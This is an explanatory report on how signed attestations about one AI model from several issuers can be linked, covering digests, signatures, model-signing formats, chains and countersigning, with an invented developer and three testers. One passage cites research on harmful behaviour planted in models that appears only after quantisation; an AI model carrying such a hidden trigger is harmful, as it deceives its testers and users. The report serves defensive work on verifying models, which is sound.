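# Linking signed attestations about one AI model from several issuers

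## What is a signed attestation about an AI model, and why link several of them?

An attestation about an AI model is a statement about that model which a named party, the issuer, has signed with a cryptographic key. The issuer may be the company that trained the model, a competing company, a professional testing firm or a government institute. The statement may give the result of a safety test, describe the training data, or identify a certain set of files as the model. Customers, regulators and other developers, whom security engineers call relying parties, use attestations to decide whether to buy, permit or build on a model. When several issuers report on one model, a relying party wants to know who stated what, whether all the statements are about the same model, and whether any are missing. The signatures show who stated what. Checking the other two requires linking the attestations,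 and most methods for doing so come from software security.

### Digests and signatures

Attestations use two pieces of cryptography. One is a hash function, which computes a short output of fixed length, the digest, from a text or file of almost any length. SHA-256, specified in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from NIST, the US standards agency, accepts any input shorter than 2^64 bits and returns 256 bits. There are far more possible inputs than digests, so some inputs must share a digest. The function is useful because nobody can feasibly find two inputs that do, or find a text that produces a given digest. Any change to the text will almost certainly change the digest.

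Suppose a developer, A, writes that its model, M, gave unsafe answers in 20 of 200 test runs. If somebody later changes the 20 to 10, anyone who kept the digest of the original text can hash the altered text and see that the digests differ.

A digest alone does not reveal who wrote the text, and whoever edits the report can compute a fresh digest for it. Digital signatures close that gap. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has two mathematically related keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In most of the schemes that the standard approves, the procedure runs like this:

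1. A computes the digest of its report, d = H(report).
2. A feeds d and its private key into the signing algorithm, which returns a signature, s.
3. The customer receives the report and s, and computes H(report) afresh.
4. The customer runs the verification algorithm on that digest, s and A's public key.

The check succeeds only if someone with A's private key signed exactly this text. A also cannot easily disown the report, because the customer can repeat the check in front of a third party. NIST calls this non-repudiation.

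Verifying a signature depends on the customer having the right public key. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate. A trusted body, called a certification authority, checks A's identity and then signs a short record that binds A's name to A's public key. Theft is a separate risk, because anyone who copies A's private key can produce signatures that verify as A's. Signature algorithms can also become insecure over time, which matters for an attestation that a court may want to check in fifteen years. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and its overview, *Digital Signatures*, lists two replacement standards that the US Secretary of Commerce approved in August 2024.

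If the certificate is sound and nobody has stolen the key, a valid signature shows only that A signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the text is true. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a proposed internet standard for signed statements about products. They concede that issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by accident. A may have miscounted, picked an easy version of the test, or lied. The signature on "20 of 200" verifies in every case, and may still verify long after someone has shown the figure to be unreliable. The signature also doesn't show that the text is complete, since A may have run five tests and written up one. Readers have only A's word even for the date on the report, unless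 somebody else recorded when it arrived.

### The parts of an attestation

The word "attestation" has two established meanings, both used in discussions of AI. Birkholz and colleagues quote a definition of each. In the hardware sense, a device signs a set of "measurements securely stored in hardware", and the party that requested them checks both the signature and the measurements. For example, a chip in a data centre might sign a measurement of the software loaded on its machine so that a remote customer can check what is running there. In the other sense, defined in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, an organisation decides that something meets certain requirements and issues a statement in its own name that their "fulfillment" has "been demonstrated".

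Birkholz and colleagues advise writers to qualify the term "attestation", so this report calls attestation by a chip "hardware attestation" and uses the bare word for a signed statement by a named party about a model. This is somewhat wider than the ISO wording, which presupposes a pass and so excludes a signed report of alarming test results, even though a relying party probably needs that report more than any other document. SCITT has a neutral term, "signed statement", whose content can be any information about a product.

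An attestation in this wide sense has five parts.

| Part | Purpose | In A's attestation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Names the party that answers for the statement | Developer A |
| Subject | Identifies the model, by a digest or an agreed identifier | Model M |
| Type of claim | Tells readers and software how to interpret the content | Safety test result |
| Content | Gives the findings; for test results, the report | Unsafe answers in 20 of 200 runs, with the test and its settings |
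| Signature | Binds the issuer to everything above | A value computed with A's private key |

Existing formats arrange these parts differently. The in-toto *Statement layer specification*, which defines a common format for software attestations, has fields for the subject and its digest, the type of claim (the "predicate type") and the content (the "predicate"). It has no field for the issuer, because the signature on an outer wrapper identifies them. SCITT requires identifiers for both issuer and subject in a signed header.

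Under either arrangement, the signature must cover the subject. Otherwise anyone could detach a good test result from M and attach it to a worse model. Software that follows the in-toto format matches subjects only by digest and treats the name as optional. This is strict, but it doesn't specify how several parties should arrive at the same digest for a model made of many large files.

### The claimant model

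The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that draws on staff from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Anthropic and others. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends what it calls the claimant model for the AI supply chain. A model's producer makes one or more claims about the model, each as a signed attestation. The consumer decides whether to trust the identity behind a claim, then validates the signature, and only then believes the content. If a claim turns out to be false, the consumer trusts its author less in future.

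CoSAI sorts the claims into three categories. An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A generic property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score, and includes A's "20 of 200". Every claim ends with "as attested by identity A", so the customer who validates the signature learns that A vouches for a 10% rate of unsafe answers, but not whether M really has that rate. CoSAI states explicitly that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

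Integrity attestations are the furthest along in practice. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, whereas CoSAI said the corresponding open-source library would support signed provenance claims in future releases.

CoSAI took the model from work on transparency logs, where it has more roles. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a document that accompanies Google's open-source log software, describes a claimant, who makes a claim, and a believer, who acts on it but would not have done so had it been false. It also describes a verifier, who can check the claim, and an arbiter, who acts on reports of false claims. In its example of website certificates, a certification authority claims that it is authorised to certify a certain key for a certain domain, and the browser relies on that claim. Only the domain's owner can verify the claim, and the browser's vendor can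 remove a dishonest authority from its list.

For model M, the claimant is A and the believer is the customer. The verifier must have access to M and the means to run the test again. CoSAI refers its readers to a Google TrustFabric tutorial, *The Claimant Model*, which suggests regulators, the technology press and security companies as arbiters for a phone maker's updates. Similar groups could do this for AI. CoSAI's short version says little about the verifier. Consumers withdraw their trust "if it turns out" that a claim was false, but somebody has to find that out. CoSAI does allow parties other than the producer to add their own attestations about a model's capabilities, and outside testers would naturally fit this role.

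Trillian's document also requires that the claimant sign the claim, that a reader be able to derive it from the statement without further context, and that it be falsifiable. "M is safe" is not falsifiable, but "M gave unsafe answers in 20 of 200 runs of this test at these settings" is, because another laboratory can repeat the runs.

Compound claims are harder to verify. The document gives the example of a claimant who hands someone an integer and says that it is prime and that nobody else has received it. Anyone can check that the number is prime, but checking that nobody else received it requires knowing what every other recipient got. A's report raises the same problem if A implies that it did only those 200 runs, because an outside laboratory can repeat the test but cannot see any runs that A discarded.

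How much checking a believer needs depends on the stakes. A company that uses M to draft routine emails can reasonably take A's word and rely on others to catch a false claim later. Trillian's name for this is "trust but verify". A hospital would want confirmation before using M, which is "verify before use". "Trust but verify" works only if a verifier can discover every claim that anybody relies on, and signatures do not ensure this.

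### Why separate signatures are not enough

In the example of A and M, which is entirely invented, A registers M by publishing a signed entry with an identifier that others can use to refer to the model. A then signs a test plan that names three outside parties: B, a rival developer; C, an independent evaluator; and D, a government institute. Under the plan, each of them is to run the same safety test 200 times and report by a fixed date. A also runs the test.

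| Party | Role | Report due | Unsafe answers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer of M | – | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| C | Independent evaluator | 1 May | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| B | Rival developer | 15 May | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| D | Government institute | 1 June | No report ever appears |

In June a customer asks A for the evidence on M, and A's sales department sends one attestation from A and one from C. The customer does everything that CoSAI recommends. It trusts both names, both signatures validate, and both attestations have M as their subject. The figures also agree, at 44 unsafe answers in 400 runs, or 11%, and the customer buys.

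With B's report, the customer would have counted 86 in 600, a little over 14%. More importantly, it would have known that one tester found twice A's rate, and it could have asked why. Both attestations are genuine and may be accurate, but the customer never received B's, and a verification algorithm can only check the documents it is given.

B may be wrong. It competes with A and has reasons to find fault with M, so a customer might well read its report and discount it. But the customer should make that decision, and in this case A's sales department made it instead.

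transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes the same weakness from the opposite side. A phone's updater installs whatever carries the manufacturer's valid signature. If a thief steals the signing key and prepares a malicious update for one targeted user, that user's phone accepts it, and no one else ever sees the file. The phone's owner received a document too many and A's customer one too few, but the cause is common to both. A signature lets one reader check one document, and gives that reader no view of what other readers have.

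The SCITT standard (Birkholz et al.) also acknowledges that issuers can refuse to enter their statements in a public log, or enter only some of them. It advises relying parties to reject any statement that lacks a log operator's proof of entry. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help with B's report, which the relying party never received.

D's silence is harder still to interpret. B's report at least exists, and anyone with a copy can produce it. D may have run short of staff, never obtained access to M, or found something alarming and passed it on in private. The customer can't tell which of these happened and, without the test plan, can't even tell whether anyone asked D for a test. A customer who has read the plan knows that D's report was due on 1 June, and has grounds to call its absence an omission.

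The plan, however, is also an attestation from A, and the sales department can leave it out of the envelope too. Suppose C had copied the plan's digest into its report before signing. A customer who has only C's report can then see that a plan exists and ask A for it. If A sends a version with B and D removed, its digest will not match the one in C's report. If A refuses, the customer at least knows that A is withholding the plan. The digest in C's report is a link, which is anything inside or around two attestations that lets a relying party verify that they belong together. Through this link, the customer can also learn that B's and D's reports exist and ask for them.

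## How do different issuers show that they mean the same model?

The attestations from A, B and C all have M as their subject, but this shows only that three parties wrote down the same identifier. Testers who have the model's files can compute an identifier from them, but testers who only send prompts to A's servers must get most of it from A, so their attestations are much harder to link.

### One digest for many files

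A model usually consists of several files, including the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file is signed separately, users could mix files that don't belong together and every signature would still verify.

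Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a format that covers the whole set with one signature. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and the open-source project Sigstore maintains software for it. Signing has four steps:

1. The software computes a digest of every file in the model's folder. For very large files it can hash portions separately.
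2. It lists each file's path beside its digest. This list is the manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a fixed form, so that the same entries always give the same bytes, and derives a single root digest from it.
4. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

In simplified notation, the root digest is R = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ), where H is the hash function, h₁ to hₙ are the digests of the n files in a fixed order, and ‖ means joining end to end. A change to any file therefore changes R. CoSAI recommends the format. It values the root digest because different documents can use this one short value to refer to a whole model.

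To verify a model, a user checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this on IBM's small Granite 3.2 2B model. Verification succeeded on the original folder, but deleting the configuration file made it fail with a "signature mismatch", even though the weights were intact.

If A gives C a copy of M's files, C doesn't need to ask A for the digest. puerco (2025), a contributor to the Sigstore software, proposed a command that computes the root digest without signing anything. The calculation uses neither party's key, so C will get the same root digest, R, as A if it has A's files and uses A's settings. C can then sign its test result with R as the subject. This is the strongest way to identify a model, because a relying party who sees R in both attestations knows that each issuer could have computed it independently.

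Two issuers can get different root digests for the same model if their settings differ. SHA-256 is the default, but Sigstore also supports two other hash functions and lets users exclude files from the calculation. By default it skips only those that belong to Git, the version-control system. IBM tells users to check, before verifying its Granite models, that they have downloaded the large weight files completely and that nobody has added, removed or modified anything. If C saves a page of notes in M's folder and then hashes the folder, C gets a different root digest even though the model behaves identically. Comparing the manifests would reveal the extra file, since all the other entries would match, but software that compares only root digests would treat the two as different models.

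Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the subject of a signed statement as a list of file paths with their digests, whereas puerco's command produces a single root digest as the subject. Issuers therefore have to agree on a method for identifying the model before they test, and should record that method next to the digest.

In a proposal on the software's discussion page, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean describes how several issuers could each use a model's root digest as the subject of their attestations. The example follows a model from its producer to a public registry and then into a company. The producer signs the model, and the registry signs what it received. The company's security team attests that it has checked the earlier attestations, and its quality team adds its own test results. The company's production server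 checks for the security and quality attestations before it runs the model. Hugging Face, the registry in the example, did not yet sign the models it received. ralphbean also recommends that anyone who moves a model to a container registry store the attestations outside the model's package, because otherwise each new attestation would change the digest that identifies the model.

### Modified copies

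Many users fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or quantise it (store its weights at lower precision to save memory) and never run the original files. Either process produces new files with a new digest. CoSAI wants whoever produces a modified copy to give it a new signature, and applies the same rule to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

This is the right default for safety results, because a fine-tuned copy of M may have lost the behaviour that A tested. But a digest doesn't show how large a change was. It changes to an unrelated value whether someone corrects a typo in the documentation or trains M to ignore its safety rules. To connect a copy with its original, somebody has to sign a statement that names both.

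*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record for quantised copies. It contains the digests of the original and the copy, the method, a digest of the conversion program, and the numerical error introduced in each layer. A recipient can reject a copy whose errors are unusually large. Sharif cites research in which attackers planted harmful behaviour that appeared only after quantisation, with a success rate of 88.7%, so a recipient cannot assume that a copy of a well-behaved model behaves well. If its issuer is honest, the record establishes where the copy came from, but a new test is needed to find out whether A's "20 of 200" still holds for the copy. That test should have the copy's digest as its subject.

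### Why a model's name is a weak identifier

Developers of closed models don't release the weights. In the example, suppose B and C test M by sending prompts through A's public interface, as A's customers do. They have no files to hash, so the obvious substitute for a hash is the name A sells the model under.

Different names for the same model can cause confusion even when nobody intends it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published test results for 5,816 models from sources that used inconsistent identifiers. One model may appear as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 or OpenAI GPT-4. The system records these aliases and maps them to one stable identifier so that results for a single model don't end up in several unconnected records.

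An alias table handles one model with many names, but one name for a closed model can also cover several systems, because the developer can replace the weights behind it without telling anyone. The name gpt-4-0613 looks like a particular version, while gpt-4 might refer to whatever the developer is serving that week. Merging the two names is misleading unless they refer to the same weights, which the table's keeper can't determine from the names alone.

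Resellers add to the uncertainty. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. The auditors identified 17 such services, which appeared in 187 research papers. The services' performance differed from the official models' by up to 47.21%, and 45.83% of the endpoints they evaluated failed a check of the model's identity. Some endpoints passed the check but still behaved differently. Undeclared changes to the prompt, shortened inputs and altered settings can all cause this.

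The same applies to a developer's own service. Testers there test a whole system, which includes the weights and may also include a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text) and filters that block certain requests or answers. Suppose A relaxes an output filter on 3 May, after C has finished and before B begins. The weights have not changed, so a correct digest of them would match in both reports, but the system B tests lets more unsafe answers through. The filter could account for some or all of the gap between C's 12% and B's 21%.

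### A fuller subject record

For a closed model, then, the subject should be a record of the system that the tester reached and of when the tester reached it. Reuel and colleagues already look for some of the necessary details in published results, including the prompt template and the settings that control randomness and the length of answers. A usable record for C's report would have at least these fields:

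| Field | In C's report on M (invented) | Who knows it first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Name and access route | "M", over A's public interface | C |
| Dates of access | 20 to 27 April | C |
| Requests | Digest of the 200 prompts, with all settings that C chose | C |
| Weights | Root digest R and the method that produced it | A |
| System configuration | Digest of A's system prompt; weights quantised to 8 bits | A |
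| Safeguards | Input filter version 3, output filter version 5 | A |

Recording the dates takes little effort and is often useful. If A later announces that it changed a filter on 3 May, a relying party can immediately tell that C's report came before the change and B's came after.

C can vouch for half of the record from its own observations, but everything that would identify the model itself comes from A (third column). A digest of the system prompt would let B and C check that A gave them both the same value, but not that the prompt was in use.

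### Connecting an interface to a digest

The simplest connection is a statement that A signs. In Sharif's design, the developer first signs a digest of the weights, then signs a deployment record that ties that digest to one running service and a new public key. The service uses the matching private key to sign each answer together with the digest of the weights, a digest of the prompt, the time and a running number. C can trace any answer from its signature to the deployment record, and from there to the signed digest. C should keep copies of everything, because Sharif recommends replacing the answer-signing keys at least monthly and removing an old key from the public list after a further 30 days. A customer who checks C's report a year later would not find the key there.

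Sharif's method hashes the weights layer by layer or in one sequence, whereas the OpenSSF method hashes files, so they give different digests for the same model. A's deployment record would therefore not match the R in A's registration unless A signed a statement that both digests identify the same model. Sharif's method comes from an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. According to the draft, no production system yet signed individual answers in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data.

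Guan's AEX is a more modest proposal, for which the developer need not disclose anything about the weights. It adds a signed object to the replies of existing interfaces, and works like this:

1. C sends its prompt with a request for a signature and a random value, called a nonce, that it has never used before.
2. A's service puts the request into a standard form and computes a digest of it, including the nonce.
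3. The service computes a second digest, of the answer.
4. It signs the two digests together and attaches the signature to the reply.
5. C recomputes both digests from what it sent and what it received, and checks the signature against A's public key.

If a model sends its answer in pieces, the service links the pieces in a chain. The chain begins with a value derived from the request, and each new value is the digest of the previous value joined to the digest of the next piece. Dropping, inserting or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the service signs. Some intermediaries rewrite prompts for legitimate reasons, and AEX lets them sign a note of what they changed, so C can tell a declared change from a secret one.

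Guan built a prototype and ran it 100 times over five scenarios. Every run passed verification, and the median time for a check was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. The tests used a simple simulator instead of a language model and ran on one machine, so the timings are weak evidence of how fast it would be in a large commercial service, but they suggest that the cryptography would add hardly any delay.

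C gets 200 signed exchanges. If C publishes 24 unsafe answers, A cannot plausibly deny that its service produced them, and C cannot have altered them. But Guan says explicitly that AEX doesn't prove exact model identity. The signature doesn't show which weights produced an answer or that there was no hidden system prompt. And if C went through a reseller that signed with its own key, C would have proof only of what the reseller sent.

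Hardware attestation addresses the question that AEX leaves open. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, argues that an operator's signed account of its own system is obviously flawed because "the witness is also the suspect". The remedy is to have a chip in the serving machine accumulate digests of the software as the machine starts. The chip signs these digests together with a nonce from an outside checker, so that an old reply will be rejected. If the machine also feeds a digest of the model into the chip, the signed values will reveal a substituted model.

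Sokolov tested this on four cases. An unmodified machine passed. When Sokolov changed the digest that stood for the model, the checker reported a mismatch. It also detected a replayed reply and rejected a forged record of the outcome, because the chip had signed a digest of the genuine record. However, the chip was emulated in software, the "model" was a placeholder digest and the checker was a minimal substitute for a real one. The experiment shows that the protocol can work, but provides no evidence about how well real hardware would resist a determined operator.

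Even with real chips, C would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever checks the values, and Sokolov notes that not all operators currently record a measurement of the model in the chip. C would also learn only about the machine that answered C. A could send C's prompts to a machine with the registered weights and its customers' prompts to a machine with different weights, so a customer who wants the same assurance has to run the check on their own connection.

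Statistical fingerprinting needs no cooperation from A. Guan describes two forms. In LLMmap, the tester sends chosen prompts and infers from the answers which known model is probably behind the interface. In Model Equality Testing, the tester collects answers from the interface and from a reference copy, then tests statistically whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. Both methods yield probabilities, and a detected difference could lie in the weights, the system prompt, a filter or the randomness settings. If the test finds no difference, the sample may have been too small to detect a slight change. Model Equality Testing also requires reference answers from a source the tester trusts, which for a closed model is often the developer.

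### When A is the only source

Suppose A signs a statement that it served the weights with digest R to both B and C. B and C have no other information about which weights they were served, so both copy R into their subject records. A customer now has attestations from three issuers, with valid signatures and matching digests, but B and C took their digests from A's statement. The customer might reasonably mistake this for three parties confirming which model they tested. If A had given C a more cautious version of M than it gave B, the signatures would still verify and the digests would still match.

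B and C can at least avoid presenting A's claim about R as their own. C should sign a statement that it tested the service that A offered as M from 20 to 27 April, and that A states that the service was running R. If C marks the source of each field in a form that software can read, a relying party's program can count R as a single claim by A, instead of the three claims it is otherwise likely to count.

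A's signed statement is still useful. If A has never committed to a digest, it can dismiss an awkward result by saying that C must have tested an old version. Once A has signed R for particular dates, it can hardly say that. A regulator who later obtains A's serving records can also compare them with what A signed. B and C can't make that comparison because they can't see inside A's servers.

D could reduce the dependence on A considerably if it held the weights. It could compute R from the files, run the model itself on an agreed set of prompts and give the answers to B and C, who could then test whether A's service answers in the same way. D would also need A's system prompt and filters, or the comparison would pick up differences unrelated to the weights. D would get its files from A, which could hand over one model and serve another, but the comparison should reveal this if the two models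 answer differently enough. In the example, D never reported, and the customer doesn't know whether D received any files.

B and C can also compare the answers they get from the service. Each could send it the same extra set of prompts, with the same settings, during its own test and keep the answers. If the answers clearly differ, B and C tested different systems, whatever A has signed. If they don't, a relying party has some reason to treat the two reports as describing the same system, although it might not be the one with digest R.

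## How can one issuer's attestation be tied to another's?

Even if A, B and C identify M in the same way, their attestations are separate files, so whoever passes them on can leave one out. Issuers can tie them together in six main ways, from naming the same subject to signing one joint text. The tighter methods expose more tampering, but they require more cooperation and often let someone keep an attestation out. All six are easier to use if the attestations share a format.

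### The in-toto format

in-toto builds an attestation in layers. A signed envelope surrounds the statement, which holds the subject, claim type and claim. A further layer, the bundle, groups several attestations in one file. Xygeni's *Attestation format* describes a commercial tool that uses the same layers.

The usual envelope is DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which CoSAI prefers for model signatures because it is easy to implement. Its signature covers the statement and a label for the kind of content, so nobody can pass the same bytes off as a different sort of document. In this format, C's invented report on M would look roughly like this:

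| Layer | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Content type | in-toto statement |
| Statement | Subject | A's registration entry for M, with its SHA-256 digest, E |
| Statement | Claim type | Safety test result, version 1 |
| Claim | System tested | "M", over A's public interface, 20 to 27 April |
| Claim | Weights | Root digest R, according to A |
| Claim | Test | Digest of the 200 prompts and settings |
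| Claim | Finding | Unsafe answers in 24 of 200 runs |
| Claim | Test plan | Digest P of A's signed plan |
| Envelope | Signature | A value computed with C's private key |

The subject is A's registration entry because C relies solely on A's claim for R. The entry is a small public file that anyone can hash, and it contains R, signed by A.

B has to make the same choice, or software will not connect the two reports. in-toto lets an issuer list digests from several hash functions for one subject, and two subjects match if any one digest matches. If C lists only a SHA-256 digest and B only a SHA-512 digest, the subjects don't match, even though both parties hashed the same file. The specification leaves issuers and readers to agree on which hash functions to accept. They should exclude old, broken ones, because a single matching digest is enough to match two subjects, even if its hash function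 is weak.

A customer's software checks C's report in four steps:

1. It tests every signature in the envelope against the public keys that the customer trusts, and notes whose signatures match. If none do, it rejects the report.
2. It confirms that the content is an in-toto statement and decodes it.
3. It hashes the registration entry and compares the result with the subject's digest. If they differ, it rejects the report.
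4. It passes the claim, the claim type and the names of the signers to the customer's own acceptance rules.

The first step needs only one matching signature, even if the envelope contains several. This causes trouble for two of the methods below.

### Is there a claim type for safety tests?

Software uses a claim's type to determine which fields the claim should have. The maintainers of in-toto vet a set of types for common purposes, and anyone can propose another. The test result type appears to be the closest match for C's report. In the in-toto software library, this type has fields for an overall result, the configuration, a web address, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or produced a warning.

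The type has no field for the rate C measured, though C could treat each run as a test and list 176 passes and 24 failures. The type also has no field for the method of judging an answer unsafe, so C would have to put this in the configuration. To fill in the overall result, somebody would have to decide whether a 12% failure rate counts as a pass.

Proposals for AI come somewhat closer to a claim type for safety evaluations. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a position paper that reports no experiments, lists an evaluation summary among the claims that should accompany a model's release. The summary is meant to cover minimal checks, such as tests that an update has not broken anything. Maruseac and colleagues write that OpenSSF and CoSAI are working on richer metadata for model signatures. Their examples are training data sources, the model's version, hardware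 and compliance attributes, but not test results. There seems to be no published claim type for safety evaluations, so A, B, C and D would have to write one. Otherwise each would report in its own way, and software could not compare the figures.

### Naming the same subject

The loosest way to link attestations is to give them the same subject. If A, B and C all identify the model by digest E, a customer can search for attestations with that digest and collect the results. The issuers need to agree only on how to identify the model. B can publish an attestation without telling A or C, and neither can prevent it.

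The weakness is deletion. E appears in C's report whether or not B's report exists, so a customer who has only C's learns nothing about B's. Putting all the reports into one in-toto bundle doesn't change this, because nobody signs the bundle as a whole. In its *Bundle layer specification*, in-toto warns that an attacker might delete valid attestations from a bundle, put back obsolete ones or add irrelevant ones without detection. (Sigstore also uses the word "bundle", but for something else. As Red Hat explains, a Sigstore bundle wraps a single signed envelope together with the key or certificate needed to verify it.)

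The OpenSSF model-signing project has nevertheless chosen loose links. In the design discussed in issues 586 and 587 of its model-transparency repository, attestations are independent of one another, and users are expected to guard against deletion by requiring certain attestations from certain signers. The company server in ralphbean's example applies such a rule. This design is practical in that a new report never changes an old one and an issuer doesn't need to know who else is testing.

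Whether deleting a report can harm the customer depends on how the customer words the rule. If the rule is to refuse M when any tester found more than 15% unsafe answers, B's finding of 21% should lead to a refusal, but M passes if somebody deletes B's report. If the customer instead accepts M only when reports from both B and C are present and both are below 15%, deleting B's report leads to a refusal. in-toto calls the second kind of rule monotonic, meaning that removing an attestation can never turn a refusal into an acceptance. According to the bundle specification, deletion should not be a problem for claims that follow this principle.

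Software can apply such rules automatically. SLSA (2025), a project that sets security levels for how organisations build software, describes a verifier that takes a policy and a bundle of attestations and issues a signed summary of whether they passed. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that can allow, block or quarantine a model. If the evidence is insufficient, the gate quarantines the model and records what is missing so that a person can follow it up. Either system would catch the deletion of B's report only if the customer already knew to require it.

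### Citing an earlier attestation

C's report contains P, the digest of A's test plan, so a customer who has the report can tell if A withholds or alters the plan. B could cite C's report as well as the plan.

An issuer needs a copy of an earlier attestation to cite it, but not its author's permission, so A cannot stop C from citing the plan. B cannot make anyone cite its report either, and a competitor may prefer not to.

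An attestation can link only to earlier ones. Two attestations cannot contain each other's digests, because each issuer would need the other's finished text before finishing its own. The most recent report is therefore always unprotected. In the example this is B's report, which came out on 15 May, two weeks after C's. The plan names B as a tester, so a customer can find B's name from P, but no document contains the digest of B's report.

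C must also choose whether to hash A's whole envelope or only the statement inside it. Hashing the envelope fixes A's signature as well as the text, but the digest will stop matching if somebody later adds a second signature. A digest of the statement alone will still match, but it doesn't show who signed, so C should write A's name next to it.

The customer's software may also miss the link. in-toto generally requires programs to ignore fields they don't recognise, so C can add P to an existing claim type without breaking anything. But a program written before the field existed will skip it, and won't warn the customer if the plan is missing, even though the attestation links to it.

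### A single ordered chain

Issuers can also agree that every new attestation must contain the digest of the one immediately before it. If aᵢ is the i-th signed attestation, then aᵢ contains H(aᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function. In the example, the chain might run like this:

1. A's registration of M
2. A's test plan
3. A's own report
4. C's report
5. B's report

If A alters the plan, its digest no longer matches the value in entry 3. A can rewrite entry 3 to fit, because that entry is its own, but then entry 4 no longer matches, and A can't re-sign entry 4 without C's key. So once C has added its entry, A can't change its own earlier entries undetected. A customer who has B's report can detect whether anything before it has been removed, altered or reordered. But if the sales department cuts off entry 5, the remaining four still verify, and the customer would need the digest of the latest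 entry from another source to notice.

Sharif's draft links the signed records about a single model in a chain, from an attestation about the training data through the records of the weights, any quantised copy and the deployed service to each signed answer. Each record refers to the one before it, normally by its digest, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the training data by checking every signature and reference. The link from an answer to the deployment attestation is weaker than the others, because the answer contains the deployment's identifier and the digest of the weights, but no digest of the attestation itself. The developer could apparently replace that attestation with a different one under the same identifier, and the answers would still match it.

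All the keys in Sharif's design descend from one root key, which the model's provider holds. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who stole this key could forge the entire chain. The provider could presumably do the same, since the chain requires no outsider's signature. The design also has no stage for outside testers, although C could cite the deployment attestation in its own report.

Sharif's individual draft is not a standard, and the label "Standards Track" reflects only what the author hopes it will become. The version of 31 March 2026 was set to expire on 2 October 2026, and according to its cover notice, it should be cited only as "work in progress."

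CoSAI also recommends chains of attestations to connect a model with the earlier models and other components behind it. It expects some suppliers to lack attestations, and advises organisations to verify as much of the chain as they can. This is realistic, but software that accepts an incomplete chain will also accept one from which somebody has deleted an attestation, unless it can distinguish a deleted attestation from one that never existed.

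#### When B and C extend the same entry

A chain works only if every issuer knows which entry is the latest. Suppose that in late April B finds that the latest entry is entry 3, A's own report, and copies that entry's digest into its draft. C publishes on 1 May, also linking to entry 3. On 15 May B publishes its draft without checking for newer entries. The chain now has two fourth entries, which is called a fork.

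Both entries are valid, with good signatures and the correct digest of entry 3. A customer who starts from C's report and follows the links back finds A's report, the plan and the registration, with no gap. No entry on that path contains a digest of B's report, so the sales department can send a chain that looks complete without removing any entries from it. If A then adds a fifth entry after C's, most readers will probably follow that branch and never see the other.

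B was careless here, but an issuer can also do the same thing on purpose. If B had correctly built on C's report, A could still ignore B's entry and attach its next attestation to C's report. The records would look much the same in both cases, and their dates wouldn't show which had happened, because each issuer writes its own.

One remedy is a gatekeeper who accepts an entry only if it contains the digest of the latest accepted entry. The gatekeeper would have sent B's report back, and B would have updated the digest and signed again. This prevents forks among accepted entries, but it also lets the gatekeeper reject B's reports for other reasons.

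Alternatively, the next issuer can cite both branches. If D had reported on 1 June, it could have included the digests of B's and C's reports, and anyone with D's report could have checked for both. The record would no longer be a strict chain, since it wouldn't show whether B or C reported first, but that order rarely matters for safety reports. This requires an issuer who knows about both branches and is willing to cite them, but D never reported and A has little reason to cite both.

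### Countersigning

A countersignature is a second party's signature on an attestation that another party has already signed. Suppose C countersigns A's attestation of "20 of 200". If A later signs a version with 10 in place of 20, A's signature on the new version is valid, but C's countersignature is not valid for it. A customer who requires C's countersignature will reject the new version.

C's countersignature can reveal the deletion of A's report only if C stores it separately, as its own attestation with the digest of A's report as the subject. A customer who finds that attestation will know that A's report exists, whereas a signature added to A's envelope would be deleted along with the report.

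Countersigning requires only two parties to cooperate. These might be an issuer and a model hub, since CoSAI suggests that hubs could validate existing claims as well as make new ones. But if relying parties start to refuse reports without a countersignature, the countersigner could block a report by refusing to sign it, or just by responding slowly.

#### When "seen" looks like "endorsed"

Suppose D's records office signs every document that arrives, as proof of receipt. A sends D its report, D's office adds a signature to the envelope, and A's sales department forwards it to a customer. The customer's software verifies both signatures and lists A and D as signers of the claim that M gave unsafe answers in 20 of 200 runs. The customer concludes that D, a government institute, has confirmed A's result, although D has tested nothing. Because the customer now believes that D has reported, they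 may not ask why D's report is missing.

A bare signature has no stated meaning. As SLSA's *Software attestations* explains, it might show who produced an artifact or that the artifact is fit for some purpose, so the signer and verifier have to agree on what it means. In an attestation the meaning is explicit, and the signature shows only who made the statement.

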